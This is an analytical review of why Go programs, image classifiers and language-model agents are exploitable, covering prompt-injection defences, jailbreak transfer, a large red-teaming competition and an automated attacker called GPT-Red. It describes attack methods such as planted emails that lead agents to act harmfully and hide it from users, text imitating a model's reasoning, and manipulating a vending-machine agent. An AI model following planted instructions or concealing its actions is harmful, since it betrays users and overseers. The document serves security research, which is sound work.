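In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) used reserved markers to separate instructions from data, and filtered those markers out of untrusted text so that an attacker could not forge them. They then trained models to ignore instructions planted in the data. Simple handwritten attacks almost stopped working, but strings optimised with the model's gradients still often succeeded. StruQ was also one of the twelve defences that adaptive attackers broke in 2025.

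StruQ changes both the format and the training, so it is hard to tell how much the boundary contributed. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) isolated the boundary's effect better in *ASIDE*. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers. For tokens in the data, ASIDE groups these numbers into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). The word "delete" then has one representation in a user's request and another in an email. An attacker can't change which representation a token gets, because the surrounding software decides which tokens to rotate.

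The researchers fine-tuned models with and without the rotation on ordinary instruction-following examples. The models with the rotation were less likely to follow instructions that appeared in the data, and they scored better on prompt-injection benchmarks without any training aimed at security. This is good evidence that the missing boundary contributes to the problem. But some attacks still succeeded, and a benchmark of existing attacks is a weaker test than an attacker who adapts to the new design.

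Data tokens can influence a model's output too much even when the model identifies them all correctly. The model can't ignore them entirely, because a useful summary or reply depends on what the email says. The rotation makes instructions and data easier to tell apart, but the model still has to learn how each should affect its output.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) enforced a stricter boundary outside the model in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. In their system, CaMeL, one model sees only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and blocks actions that break a security policy.

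Suppose a user asks the system to find a colleague's address in an email and send the colleague a file. Text planted in the email can't add a new step, such as deleting the user's documents, because the program exists before any model reads the email. The text could still supply a false address, so the system also needs a policy about where files may go.

CaMeL provides guarantees that training a model can't, even though the models it uses remain vulnerable on their own. This is stronger evidence for David C's explanation than any experiment on convolution provides for the architectural explanation in Go, where the failure remained after convolution, the suspected cause, was removed.

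With this protection, the system completed fewer benchmark tasks than an undefended agent. It has particular trouble when the right actions depend on the content of the untrusted text. If a user asks an agent to do whatever an email requests, the instructions have to come from the email, and separating instructions from data doesn't show which of them are safe to follow.

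## Evidence for one shared cause or several

Language models lack a boundary between instructions and data, which helps explain why they follow instructions planted in text, but this has no counterpart in Go. A more general cause could still underlie the failures in Go, vision and language. However, the failure of all three kinds of system is weaker evidence for a shared cause than it seems.

### Reichenbach's principle

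The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that if two things occur together more often than they would by chance, and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. Taking that cause into account should make the correlation disappear. For example, if two lamps in a house keep going out at the same moment, the wiring they share is probably faulty.

This principle is hard to apply to exploitable networks because finding a correlation requires systems that vary in robustness. Networks without special defences almost always fail under serious attack in all three domains, so there are few robust systems to compare with the fragile ones. Researchers could look for a correlation by applying a dozen training methods in each domain and checking whether the methods that make Go programs robust also make classifiers robust.

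Without such a comparison, we can only ask how much more likely the three failures are if they share a cause than if they have separate causes. As an illustration, suppose that three separate causes would each independently produce a failure with probability 0.8, and that a shared cause would produce all three failures with probability 0.95.

- Separate causes: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512
- Shared cause: 0.95
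- Ratio: 0.95 / 0.512 ≈ 1.86

The evidence favours a shared cause by less than two to one, so someone who began with even odds should end up about 65% confident in it.

The ratio depends mostly on how likely each failure would be without a shared cause. If separate causes each produced failure with probability 0.2, the ratio would be about 119. But failure is fairly likely when an attacker can search for any weakness at all. Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo was bound to have weak spots because nobody can compute perfect play in Go. They were less sure that an attacker could find them, and chose KataGo partly because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Lowering the figure for Go to 0.5 to reflect this raises the ratio to about three to one, which is still modest. People also tend to compare these three domains because they already know that systems in all of them fail,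 so the domains are not a fair sample.

### Predictions for five interventions

Interventions are more informative because their effects should differ depending on the cause. The table shows the effects to expect if each explanation were the main one. Most entries are inferences from how the mechanism is supposed to work, because its proponents rarely made predictions about all five interventions.

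| Intervention | Fragile features | Superposition | Sparse coverage | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More ordinary data | No reliable gain | Unclear, since the network may learn more features | Little gain while dangerous situations stay as rare | Little gain |
| Seeded rare situations | Gain if they contradict the fragile pattern | Gain only if features overlap less | Large gain on similar situations | Gain on individual cases, not on the general rule |
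| New architecture | Little gain, since the data contain the same patterns | Gain only if features overlap less | Little gain | Large gain |
| Adversarial training, tested on unseen attacks | Gain if the new attack uses the same patterns | Broad gain if features overlap less | Gain only on similar situations | Little gain |
| More run-time compute | Little gain, since reasoning relies on the same features | Little gain, for the same reason | Gain if it leads back to familiar situations | Gain only if it gets around the faulty step |

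The next table gives the observed results. A dash marks a combination that none of the studies discussed so far tested.

| Intervention | Go | Vision | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| More ordinary data | The ring weakness persisted through roughly three-quarters of KataGo's training | Very small gain after allowing for model size, on attacks that nobody optimised | Little or no gain |
| Seeded rare situations | Stopped the known ring attack but not retrained ones | — | — |
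| New architecture | A transformer still lost 78% of games to a retrained attack | Transformers still fail, and studies disagree on whether they fail less | Marking data tokens reduced prompt injection; replacing the transformer: — |
| Adversarial training, tested on unseen attacks | A newly trained ring attack still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits | Partial protection, fading when the attacker could make much larger changes | Protected against a different suffix attack, but not against strings at the start |
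| More run-time compute | About 2,400 times as much search cut the attacker's win rate from 97% to 72% | Small gain, larger after adversarial training | Large gain on clear-cut tasks, but not on ambiguous ones |

The entry for ordinary data in language comes from *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), which states that scaling up pretraining alone has brought limited robustness gains, if any. It cites a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues in which models with more pretraining compute tended to do worse on jailbreak benchmarks. Pretraining compute depends on both model size and the amount of data, so this is only indirect evidence about data.

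The results for new architectures are more useful than those for adding ordinary training data, which would fit almost any explanation. If convolution were the main cause in Go, a transformer should have done much better against rings, and it didn't. In language, changing how the model represents data did help, but that change has no equivalent in Go. Architecture therefore seems to matter in more than one domain, but not as the same cause in each.

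Seeding the training data with rare situations would best test whether the coverage explanation applies to all three domains, but the table has a result only for Go. In vision, researchers could add unusual but unattacked photographs and check whether attacks became harder. In language, they could do the same with harmless documents in rare formats. Adversarial training can't replace this test because it also teaches the network about the attack itself.

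In all three domains, adversarial training helps more against attacks close to those in training than against others. The gains can be large. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) used it on web-scale data and improved robustness on ImageNet by about 20% over the best earlier models that match pictures to text. The shared pattern is only slight evidence for a shared cause, because most learners do best on cases like the ones they trained on.

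Even within language, size helps with some unseen attacks and not others. Howe and colleagues trained models against random strings and then attacked them with strings optimised using gradients. The training reduced the attack success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75%, but it helped larger models less. Larger models had generalised better when the attacker moved a string to a different place in the text.

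### Why run-time compute has different effects

The domains differ most in how they respond to run-time compute. Zaremba and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini maths problems containing an attacker's text, which was marked as text to ignore. The attacker tried to make the models answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In many of these tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. It did not fall in the same way for requests for harmful information, because attackers kept finding versions that did not clearly break the rules.

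Zaremba and colleagues list four requirements for a model to respond safely: it must separate instructions from data, there must be a rule about what is allowed, the model must know the rule, and it must apply the rule to unfamiliar cases. Language models can therefore fail for at least four reasons, and a label such as "prompt injection" may cover several of them. The experiments tested only the fourth requirement, where extra reasoning helped.

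Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also made smaller open models more robust, but consistently made models less robust when attackers could access the reasoning itself. KataGo's search has no obvious equivalent of this problem, since an attacker in Go cannot interfere with it.

These differences are some evidence for separate causes, but search and written reasoning are different processes, so they could affect a shared weakness differently.

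Testing one intervention at a time can also be misleading. McDonald and colleagues asked models to describe a photograph of baseball players with an insulting sentence written on it. The attacker adjusted the pixels to make the model repeat the insult, and the defence was an instruction to ignore any text in the picture. They measured the attacker's error after 100 steps, with a higher error meaning a more resistant model.

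| Adversarial training | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 2.9 |
| Light | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Heavy | 13.5 | 21.2 |

The same instruction made the undefended model easier to attack but the heavily trained model harder. Someone who tested only the undefended model would have concluded that instructions are useless. The exact numbers are uncertain because each condition had only two runs, but the result suggests that two causes can interact, so removing only one may achieve little.

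### Transfer between Go programs

The transfer of attacks between systems is another possible sign of a shared cause. The cyclic adversary, which trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without further training. Players normally win that often against opponents rated about 475 and 575 Elo points above them. The adversary loses to amateurs, so the gap should be much larger and it should almost never win. Even these low win rates therefore point to a shared weakness.

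The attack's low success rates against the other two programs probably understate how much of KataGo's weakness they share, since both, like MiniGo, badly misjudged the ring positions that Wu tried on them. The attack may transfer poorly because the adversary predicts KataGo's replies, and because programs differ in style, which can make a ring easier or harder to build. Two programs can therefore share a blind spot almost completely even if an attack made for one rarely succeeds against the other.

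People are better at adapting the attack to different programs. Pelrine beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits, and other players have beaten several programs with the same attack.

KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all use convolution and self-play. Tseng and colleagues replaced convolution with a transformer that still lost to ring attacks, so they suspected self-play or deep learning in general. But networks that Ju and colleagues trained on human games instead of self-play also misjudged rings.

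Neither convolution nor self-play therefore seems necessary for the weakness. One remaining possible cause is training on games between competent players, in which rings rarely decide the result. The evidence does not prove this explanation, because nobody removed both convolution and self-play at once, and either might be enough to cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues' transformer still learned by self-play, and all of Ju and colleagues' full-board networks contained some convolution.

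### Transfer between image classifiers and between language models

Image perturbations often transfer much better than the cyclic adversary did. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, trained ten copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. Perturbations made for some copies fooled the others about as often as they fooled their targets, or slightly less often. The researchers then attacked the networks' internal activity instead of changing the images. These attacks worked just as well on their targets but mostly failed on the other copies.

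They explain the difference with two networks that give identical outputs for every input, but store their internal numbers differently. Any change to the input must affect both outputs equally. A change to the internal numbers need not. Suppose the second network's internal numbers are a random rotation of the first's. The share of the harm that carries over is

*R* = *w* · (*Qw*) / ‖*w*‖²

where *w* is the direction in which the first network reads its answer and *Q* is the rotation. *R* has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√*H*, where *H* is the number of internal dimensions. With 512 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.04. The second network would typically suffer only a few per cent of the harm, and would be as likely to benefit as to suffer.

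Language models behave similarly. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work by Zou and colleagues in which nonsense suffixes made for open models also worked on commercial ones. But when Gupta and colleagues optimised internal vectors instead of words, their attacks rarely worked on other models, even ones with the same number of internal dimensions.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, report the most thorough failure to transfer attacks between models. They tested over 40 models that take both pictures and text, and optimised pictures to make the models answer harmful requests. The pictures always worked on the models they were made for but hardly ever on others, even those that shared the same image-processing network or language model. Optimising pictures against eight models at once did not help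 them work on other models.

Partial transfer appeared only between nearly identical models. When models started from the same components and one trained on extra data, an optimised picture raised the second model's score for harmful and helpful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the model it was optimised against. A different training schedule prevented transfer. However, Schaeffer and colleagues got strong transfer to most of the remaining models by attacking eight nearly identical models together.

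Gupta and colleagues suggest that an image acts like a change to the language model's internal activity because it reaches the model through a trained connector. In support, they found that text suffixes did transfer between such models, with success rates from 0% to 100%. Their explanation can't be complete, because altered images made to fool Google's Bard fooled OpenAI's o1 46% of the time. Images can therefore transfer between models of this kind when the attacker only wants a wrong label.

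### What transfer says about causes

How well an attack transfers between two systems seems to depend on how alike they are. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tried 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 language models. They measured the similarity of two models by checking whether harmless prompts with close internal representations in one model also had close representations in the other. No pair of very similar models had weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer.

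Angell and colleagues also increased the similarity between two models by training one to imitate the other's answers to harmless requests. Jailbreaks made for the imitator then worked better on the model it had copied. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because they changed the similarity themselves, without using any of the copied model's responses to harmful requests.

Attacks that transfer between systems in the same domain can show that those systems learned similar things from similar training, but not that a classifier and a Go program fail for the same reason. KataGo isn't trained on photographs, so a perturbation that fools every image classifier isn't evidence about how KataGo evaluates rings of stones. Likewise, planted instructions that carry over from one language-model agent to another don't show that these agents fail for the same reason as classifiers or Go programs.

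Even within one domain, transfer is an unreliable test of whether two systems have the same kind of weakness. Overlapping features caused the failures in all the artificial networks that Stevinson and colleagues studied, and the networks differed only in how those features were arranged. Yet in one condition, only 5% of attacks transferred.

### An explanation that covers every case

In Go, vision and language, training rewards average performance, so ordinary training won't reliably remove the mistakes that mainly help attackers. But this shared explanation is little help in predicting where a system will fail, how easily an attacker can find the failure or how long the failure will last.

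KataGo's two best-known weaknesses differed in how easily they could be fixed. One hand-written rule stopped the attack that made it pass too early. The cyclic attack took over a hundred times as much compute to find, and variants of it still worked after repeated attempts to fix the weakness. Training rewarded average performance in both cases, so the difference must have a more specific cause.

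Gorton and Lewis make a more specific proposal. They suggest that ordinary training keeps the average interference between features low, while adversarial training has to keep the worst-case interference low. They argue that superposition could explain six facts about adversarial examples:

- nearly all networks have them
- the perturbations look like noise
- attacks transfer
- adversarial training is expensive and lowers ordinary accuracy
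- robust networks are easier to interpret
- networks can learn from mislabelled attacked pictures

This attempt at a single explanation makes testable claims, but the list describes attacks on images. A ring of stones in Go and an instruction in an email do not look like noise, and a person can understand and use both without a computer. The nonsense suffixes that work on language models resemble image perturbations much more closely.

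The failures might therefore group better by type of attack than by domain. Noise-like attacks on images and text could share a cause, such as interference, while failures involving rings of stones in Go and planted instructions in text come from learned rules that fail in unusual situations. This is speculative, since nobody has shown that interference explains adversarial suffixes. If this grouping is right, the failures have neither a single shared cause nor a separate cause for each domain.

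Even attacks on one kind of classifier can have several causes. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with different amounts of weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. As weight decay increased, the networks' internal activity fell from about 29 effective dimensions to 6, and the correlation between the overlaps of class directions and an attack's side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Interference in the final layer therefore explained the structure of attacks well in networks with high weight decay but poorly in those with low weight decay, although all were trained on the same images.

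Stevinson and colleagues point out that an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change. Fixing that weakness can expose the next one, so an attacker's success after a repair does not show whether the original cause remains or the attacker is now exploiting a different one.

### General neglect and local mistakes

The general and specific explanations can be combined. Training on average performance leaves mistakes uncorrected in rare situations, and causes specific to each domain determine what those mistakes are. In Go, self-play did little to teach KataGo about rings, and some faulty shortcut led it to judge doomed rings safe. Language models were trained on too few hostile documents, and because they receive instructions and data in a single stream of tokens, they can easily mistake data for instructions.

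This view fits several results that a single cause does not easily explain. In two cases, changing a possible local cause affected how the system failed more than whether it failed. Replacing convolution changed the details of the ring attack but did not remove it. In Stevinson and colleagues' vision transformers, widening the narrow layer greatly changed the side effects of attacks but hardly changed accuracy under attack.

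The main objection to rarity as the shared cause is that networks usually handle new inputs well. Nearly every photograph a classifier processes is new to it, as is nearly every Go position a network evaluates after the opening. A new situation can cause mistakes only if what the network learned elsewhere does not carry over to it, which depends on the network's features, representations and architecture. These supposedly domain-specific causes would then determine both which mistakes appear and which situations count as rare, so the shared cause would explain almost nothing.

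KataGo's repairs support this objection, because new ring attacks still worked after KataGo had played 18% of its training games against ring-building adversaries. A person sees all of these variants as the same trap. If a defender of the layered view replied that each new variant was rare, rarity would then depend on how the network generalises, which is the point of the objection.

If fragile features improve accuracy on ordinary pictures, training encourages a vision network to rely on them, and a developer who reduces that reliance may have to give up some accuracy. In Go, by contrast, correcting the mistake about rings would bring little benefit in ordinary games but would not make correct play any worse. Calling both problems "neglect" hides this difference, which matters for fixing them.

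A weaker form of the layered view is still plausible, in which average-case training explains why some mistakes persist but does not cause all of them. Researchers could test it by varying the share of dangerous situations in training while keeping the architecture fixed, then doing the reverse. The tests would need to cover Go, vision and language, with a new attack against each system. If the share had a similar effect in all three domains, even on attacks unlike those in training, the case for a general cause would be much stronger.

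## Which explanations support predictions about general AI agents

People already use KataGo's losses to predict how AI agents will fail, although nobody has run the experiments that could show whether networks for Go, vision and language are exploitable for the same reason. An agent here is a language model that acts through tools, such as a browser, an email account or a code editor. Whether KataGo's losses support a prediction about agents depends on the prediction and on why KataGo lost.

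### Four claims in one

The inference from Go to agents usually bundles four claims together.

- Existence: some attack on the agent works.
- Cheap search: an attacker can find one with far less effort than it took to build the agent.
- Portability: the attack also works on other agents, or a person can learn to carry it out.
- Incomplete repair: training the agent to resist one version of the attack leaves other versions open.

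The cyclic attack supports all four claims in Go, but in other domains some could hold without the others. The claim that an exploitable input exists is nearly trivial and doesn't need evidence from KataGo. An agent that reads the open web can receive more inputs than anyone could check, and unless it handles all of them perfectly, some input will lead it to do harm.

Incomplete repair matters most to developers, because it determines whether finding and fixing attacks will ever produce a safe agent. The amount repaired in each round of training also matters. After ten rounds, about one in a thousand of the original attacks still work if each round removes half of those remaining, compared with about 90% if each round removes 1%.

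The table shows which claims each explanation would carry over to agents.

| Explanation | Claims that would carry over | What must hold in the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coverage | Existence, cheap search and portability; incomplete repair if the agent also generalises narrowly | Attackers can create situations that training rarely visits |
| Fragile features | Existence, cheap search, and portability between agents with similar training data | It relies on patterns that an attacker can reverse without changing the right action |
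| Superposition | Existence, and cheap search if the attacker can finely adjust the input | Overlaps between features affect its actions, and further training does not remove them |
| Convolution | None | It would have to be convolutional |
| One stream for instructions and data | Existence, cheap search and portability | It reads untrusted text |

Most of the evidence for fragile features and superposition comes from image classifiers, and neither explanation has direct support in Go. Using them to predict agents' failures therefore means extrapolating from vision, and the evidence from KataGo doesn't strengthen the prediction. Superposition also gives little reason to expect that a person could carry out an attack by hand. The mixing of instructions and data in a single stream is a good reason to worry about agents, but the evidence for this explanation also comes from one domain, language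 models.

An explanation based on convolution would not support predictions about general AI agents. However, the transformer Go network also lost to ring attacks, which showed that the failure does not require convolution.

Sparse training coverage is the explanation with the most support in Go, and it is also the most applicable to general AI agents. An attack can exist wherever an agent's training has a harmful gap, but to find it easily, the attacker must also be able to get the agent into that gap. Someone who writes an email that the agent will read can do this directly, while someone who plants text on an obscure web page has to wait for the agent to visit. The attack will also work on other agents only if they have similar gaps, which is likely when developers train on much the same text.

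Gaps left by incomplete repair do harm only if the agent generalises poorly from nearby cases. KataGo did not learn general principles from its repairs, but if other agents do, the most worrying prediction from Go will be wrong.

### Comparing mechanisms where they are likely to differ

The philosopher Daniel Steel examined inferences of this kind in *Across the Boundaries*, a book on extrapolation in biology and social science. Russo (2009) notes in *Comparative process tracing* that social scientists call the problem external validity.

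Toxicologists test chemicals on rats to learn how the chemicals affect people. The tests are informative only if rats and people respond alike, but someone who already knew how people respond would not need the tests, a problem known as the extrapolator's circle.

Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the mechanism in the animal step by step, then compare it with the human one at the steps where the two are most likely to differ. For example, aflatoxin, a poison from mould, causes liver cancer in rats much more readily than in mice, largely because mouse livers are better at neutralising its toxic form. Researchers can examine that step in human livers to decide which animal is the better guide. If differences early in the process can affect the outcome only through a later step, comparing the later step is enough.

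*Models and mechanisms*, an article on animal experiments, argues that any account of extrapolation must explain how an inference from a model to a target can be sound despite relevant differences between them, and how anyone can tell that the model is suitable while knowing little about the target. Both challenges arise in extrapolating from KataGo to general AI agents, since the two differ in many ways and researchers understand the agents' inner workings poorly. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott suggests that many problems in research on language models are questions about the limits of extrapolation.

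Under the coverage explanation, the steps to compare are how training leaves a mistake in place, how the attacker practices, how the attacker steers the system into a trap, whether search or reasoning catches the mistake, and how far repairs spread.

Steel's shortcut is useful for studying agents because researchers can measure how often attacks succeed without first working out how an agent's training data compare with KataGo's. KataGo is then most useful for predicting what is harder to measure, such as whether an agent that resists current attacks will also resist those developed over the next year.

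### Where agents differ from KataGo

KataGo's weights stayed fixed while the adversary trained against them, whereas developers update deployed agents. OpenAI, for example, describes using automated attackers to find exploits in its Atlas browser agent so that it can patch them before criminals use them. An attack on an agent may therefore stop working soon after someone finds it. This helps the defender only partly, because a huge number of users share each version of a model, and an attacker can reuse a working attack on many of them before the next update.

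The Go adversary could also play unlimited practice games against KataGo and had access to the probability of each reply. Someone attacking a commercial agent has to pay for queries, may lose their account, and often cannot see the agent's instructions or tools. These limits make exploits harder to find, but they protect the agent much less when the attacker can practise on a similar model or build a good simulation of the agent.

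Go is zero-sum, so perfect play is safe against any opponent, but a general agent has no such guarantee. The agent has to use text from strangers to do its job, and becoming more suspicious of that text can make it less useful. The attacker also doesn't need to beat the agent at its whole task, since one harmful action may be enough. But an agent can stop and ask its user, which KataGo can't do mid-game. On balance, these differences probably favour the attacker.

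KataGo learned from games between near-equals, while language models learn from an enormous range of text, including descriptions of scams and attacks on computers. Language models should therefore have fewer of the blind spots that self-play produces. But agents built on these models also face a far wider range of situations than a Go program does, so broader data does not necessarily give them better coverage.

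Explicit reasoning mostly helps the defender, because an agent can use it to check whether an email has the authority to give it instructions. However, attackers can also target the reasoning, for example by planting text that imitates it. Planting such text was the most successful of 27 strategies in Dziemian and colleagues' tests, although most of the models had their reasoning turned off.

The last difference may be the most important. A person who has seen one ring attack can recognise others, but KataGo could not. Language models can often apply a rule after reading a description or a few examples. If they learn about attacks in the same way, one repair should protect against many variants, and incomplete repair would be a much smaller problem than in Go.

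### Is Go an easy case or an odd one?

Wang and colleagues expected KataGo to be hard to exploit, and Tseng and colleagues take its failure as a bad sign for open-ended applications. That inference holds only if Go is the easier case, meaning that the differences between general agents and KataGo make defence harder overall. General agents face a wider range of inputs and have no perfectly safe strategy, which makes defence harder. But updates, restricted practice, reasoning and quick learning make it easier, so failure in Go doesn't guarantee failure elsewhere.

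There are two objections to the more cautious reading, that KataGo's flaw is confined to one odd class of positions and is little evidence about anything else. The flaw's rarity isn't reassuring, because the attacker decides how often it comes up. There are also weaknesses that don't involve rings, as shown by the pass attack, the gift attack and the transformer's trouble with a corner opening.

The cautious reading does hold for the most worrying result, because rings are the only one of these weaknesses known to have survived repeated repairs. Go therefore supports the prediction that a very capable system can have a weakness that is hard to fix, but it doesn't show that most weaknesses are hard to fix.

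### 272,000 attempts on 13 models

The best public test of low-effort search for exploits in agents is the competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026. Gray Swan, a security company, ran it with several AI developers and government institutes from Britain and the United States. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes.

In the competition's 41 scenarios, agents used ordinary software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Each scenario began with an unfinished conversation between a user and an agent. Participants wrote text for one place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as an email, a code comment or a web advertisement.

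To succeed, the text usually had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and hide it from the user. In one scenario, the user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and a planted email has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Software checked the agent's actions, and a language model judged whether its final reply revealed what it had done.

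The participants made 271,588 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, about once in every 31. The prize money comes to less than $5 per successful attack, not counting the participants' time. Finding the cyclic attack on KataGo took 2,223 GPU-days, so the explanation that attacks can be found with few resources applies more strongly to these agents than to KataGo.

Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust model, with 0.5% of attack attempts succeeding, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least robust, with 8.5%. Participants found a working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate for every model, so participants were not running out of attacks.

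The conditions favoured the attackers, who could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers would usually have to guess much of this. The organisers had also turned off the filters that developers often run alongside a model. However, the competition allowed only a single planted text, so it did not measure what someone could achieve by building up an attack over several messages.

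### Attacks that work on several models

Dziemian and colleagues also tested whether attacks transfer between models by trying each of 2,679 successful attacks on every model that could process it. How well an attack transferred depended heavily on which model it had originally worked against.

The 44 attacks in this set that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by CAISI, the American government institute that took part, also stresses that attacks carried over from robust models to weaker ones but not the other way around.

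Dziemian and colleagues think that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. A simpler possibility is that attacks vary mainly in strength, and models vary mainly in how strong an attack they can resist. An attack that beats the most robust model would then usually beat the others too, even if every attack exploited the same weakness.

One participant produced a family of 63 nearly identical attacks, which presented the planted text as the controls of a simulated environment. The family worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, so a person can find one attack on an agent and reuse it widely with small changes.

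Attacks transferred better between agents than between Go programs, since the cyclic adversary rarely beat programs it had not trained against. But a Go adversary has to adapt to its opponent's replies over hundreds of moves, whereas an attacker can send the same text to any language model.

These results don't show why the attacks carry over from one model to another. All 13 models receive instructions and data in a single stream, and all were probably trained on similar text, so we would expect some attacks to transfer whether the cause is architecture or training coverage. Participants could also see what had worked on one model and adapt it for others, which may make the models' weaknesses look more alike than they are.

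### GPT-Red

The competition tested fixed models, so it can't show what happens after a repair. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It describes a project at OpenAI in which researchers trained a language model to attack other language models, then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6.

Unlike the Go adversary, GPT-Red learned against a varied population of defenders that were learning alongside it.

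1. The system picks a defender, a task, a harmful goal and a place that the attacker may edit, such as one search result.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the response and revises the attack.
3. It submits a final version, and automatic checks reject anything that a real attacker could not have done.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the task.

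Rewarding the defender for finishing the task is important, because a model could otherwise become safe by refusing to do anything.

In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders that were robust to different attacks pushed it to look for weaknesses specific to each one. An early version trained against nine defenders found attacks on individual defenders that did not always work on the other eight. Agents therefore have individual weaknesses as well as shared ones, and how widely those weaknesses appear to be shared depends partly on the search method.

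GPT-Red is an attacker trained from GPT-5.5, using about as much compute as OpenAI spends on the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's summary of the project, reports that GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from a copy of the public competition, compared with 13% for people. Attackers don't necessarily need special training, though. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, with only a prompt telling it to write an attack, did about as well as the human participants, and better still when it could practise against the defender.

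Attacks practised on an imperfect simulation of an agent can work on the real one. In one test, a language model ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, talking to customers and setting prices. GPT-Red had a description of the system and practised on a simulation of it. It then made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. Keeping a deployed agent's weights private therefore gives limited protection if an attacker can simulate the agent well.

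### How far the training spread

After GPT-Red finished training, OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. Some tests in the table involve direct injections, in which a user's message tries to override the developer's instructions. The others involve indirect injections, which arrive in material such as emails and web pages.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| People's attacks from the public competition | None worked, though the grader wrongly counted one |
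| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Under 4% of attempts worked |
| Difficult indirect attacks, datasets and domains left out of training | The model resisted more than 50% in each test, and 89% in the best |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | The model resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% worked |

The results on material left out of training are the most relevant to incomplete repair. The researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also left whole datasets and the entire coding-agent domain out of training. GPT-5.6 still resisted most of these attacks, so what it learned generalized well beyond its training cases.

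This looks better than KataGo's record with rings, and it fits the idea that language models generalise more readily from examples. Adding many varied attacks to training helped against other attacks, which is also good evidence that sparse coverage is part of the problem in language. But in the hardest of these tests, a substantial share of attacks still worked. Some of the apparent failures come from ambiguous tasks and grading errors, which Wallace and colleagues say can keep any model from a perfect score.

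The lowest failure rates call for more caution, because GPT-Red was not retrained against the finished GPT-5.6. KataGo also did extremely well against attackers that had not adapted to its repairs, then lost most of its games to a retrained one. The 0.05% failure rate could rise just as sharply against a retrained attacker.

The figure of under 4% comes from a harder test, since GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise each attack. But GPT-Red adapted only within a single task, whereas the Go adversaries changed their weights over hundreds of GPU-days. Training GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 would be the closest equivalent to the tests that KataGo failed. Until someone publishes that result, the evidence supports only a weaker form of incomplete repair for agents than for Go. Repairs to agents leave some gaps but also close many that nobody trained on.

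### Deployed agents, by surface and number of attempts

Developers now publish attack success rates in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model. The rates vary enormously with the kind of software through which the attack reaches the agent and the number of attempts the attacker gets.

The figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, come from VentureBeat. Those for two later Claude models come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and those for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol come from Cross (2026), *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

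| Model | Surface or test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 17.8% after one attempt, 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with extra safeguards | Operating a computer through its screen | 57.1% after 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 5.5% after 15 attempts |
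| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | 0% in 129 scenarios |
| GPT-6 Sol | Direct injections | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injections | 2.87% |

These tests used different attacks and scenarios, so the table is not a ranking of the companies. A single figure for one model can also be misleading. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but it failed in most cases when it was operating a computer through its screen and the attacker could keep trying. It failed there even with extended reasoning turned on, so reasoning was not enough to protect it.

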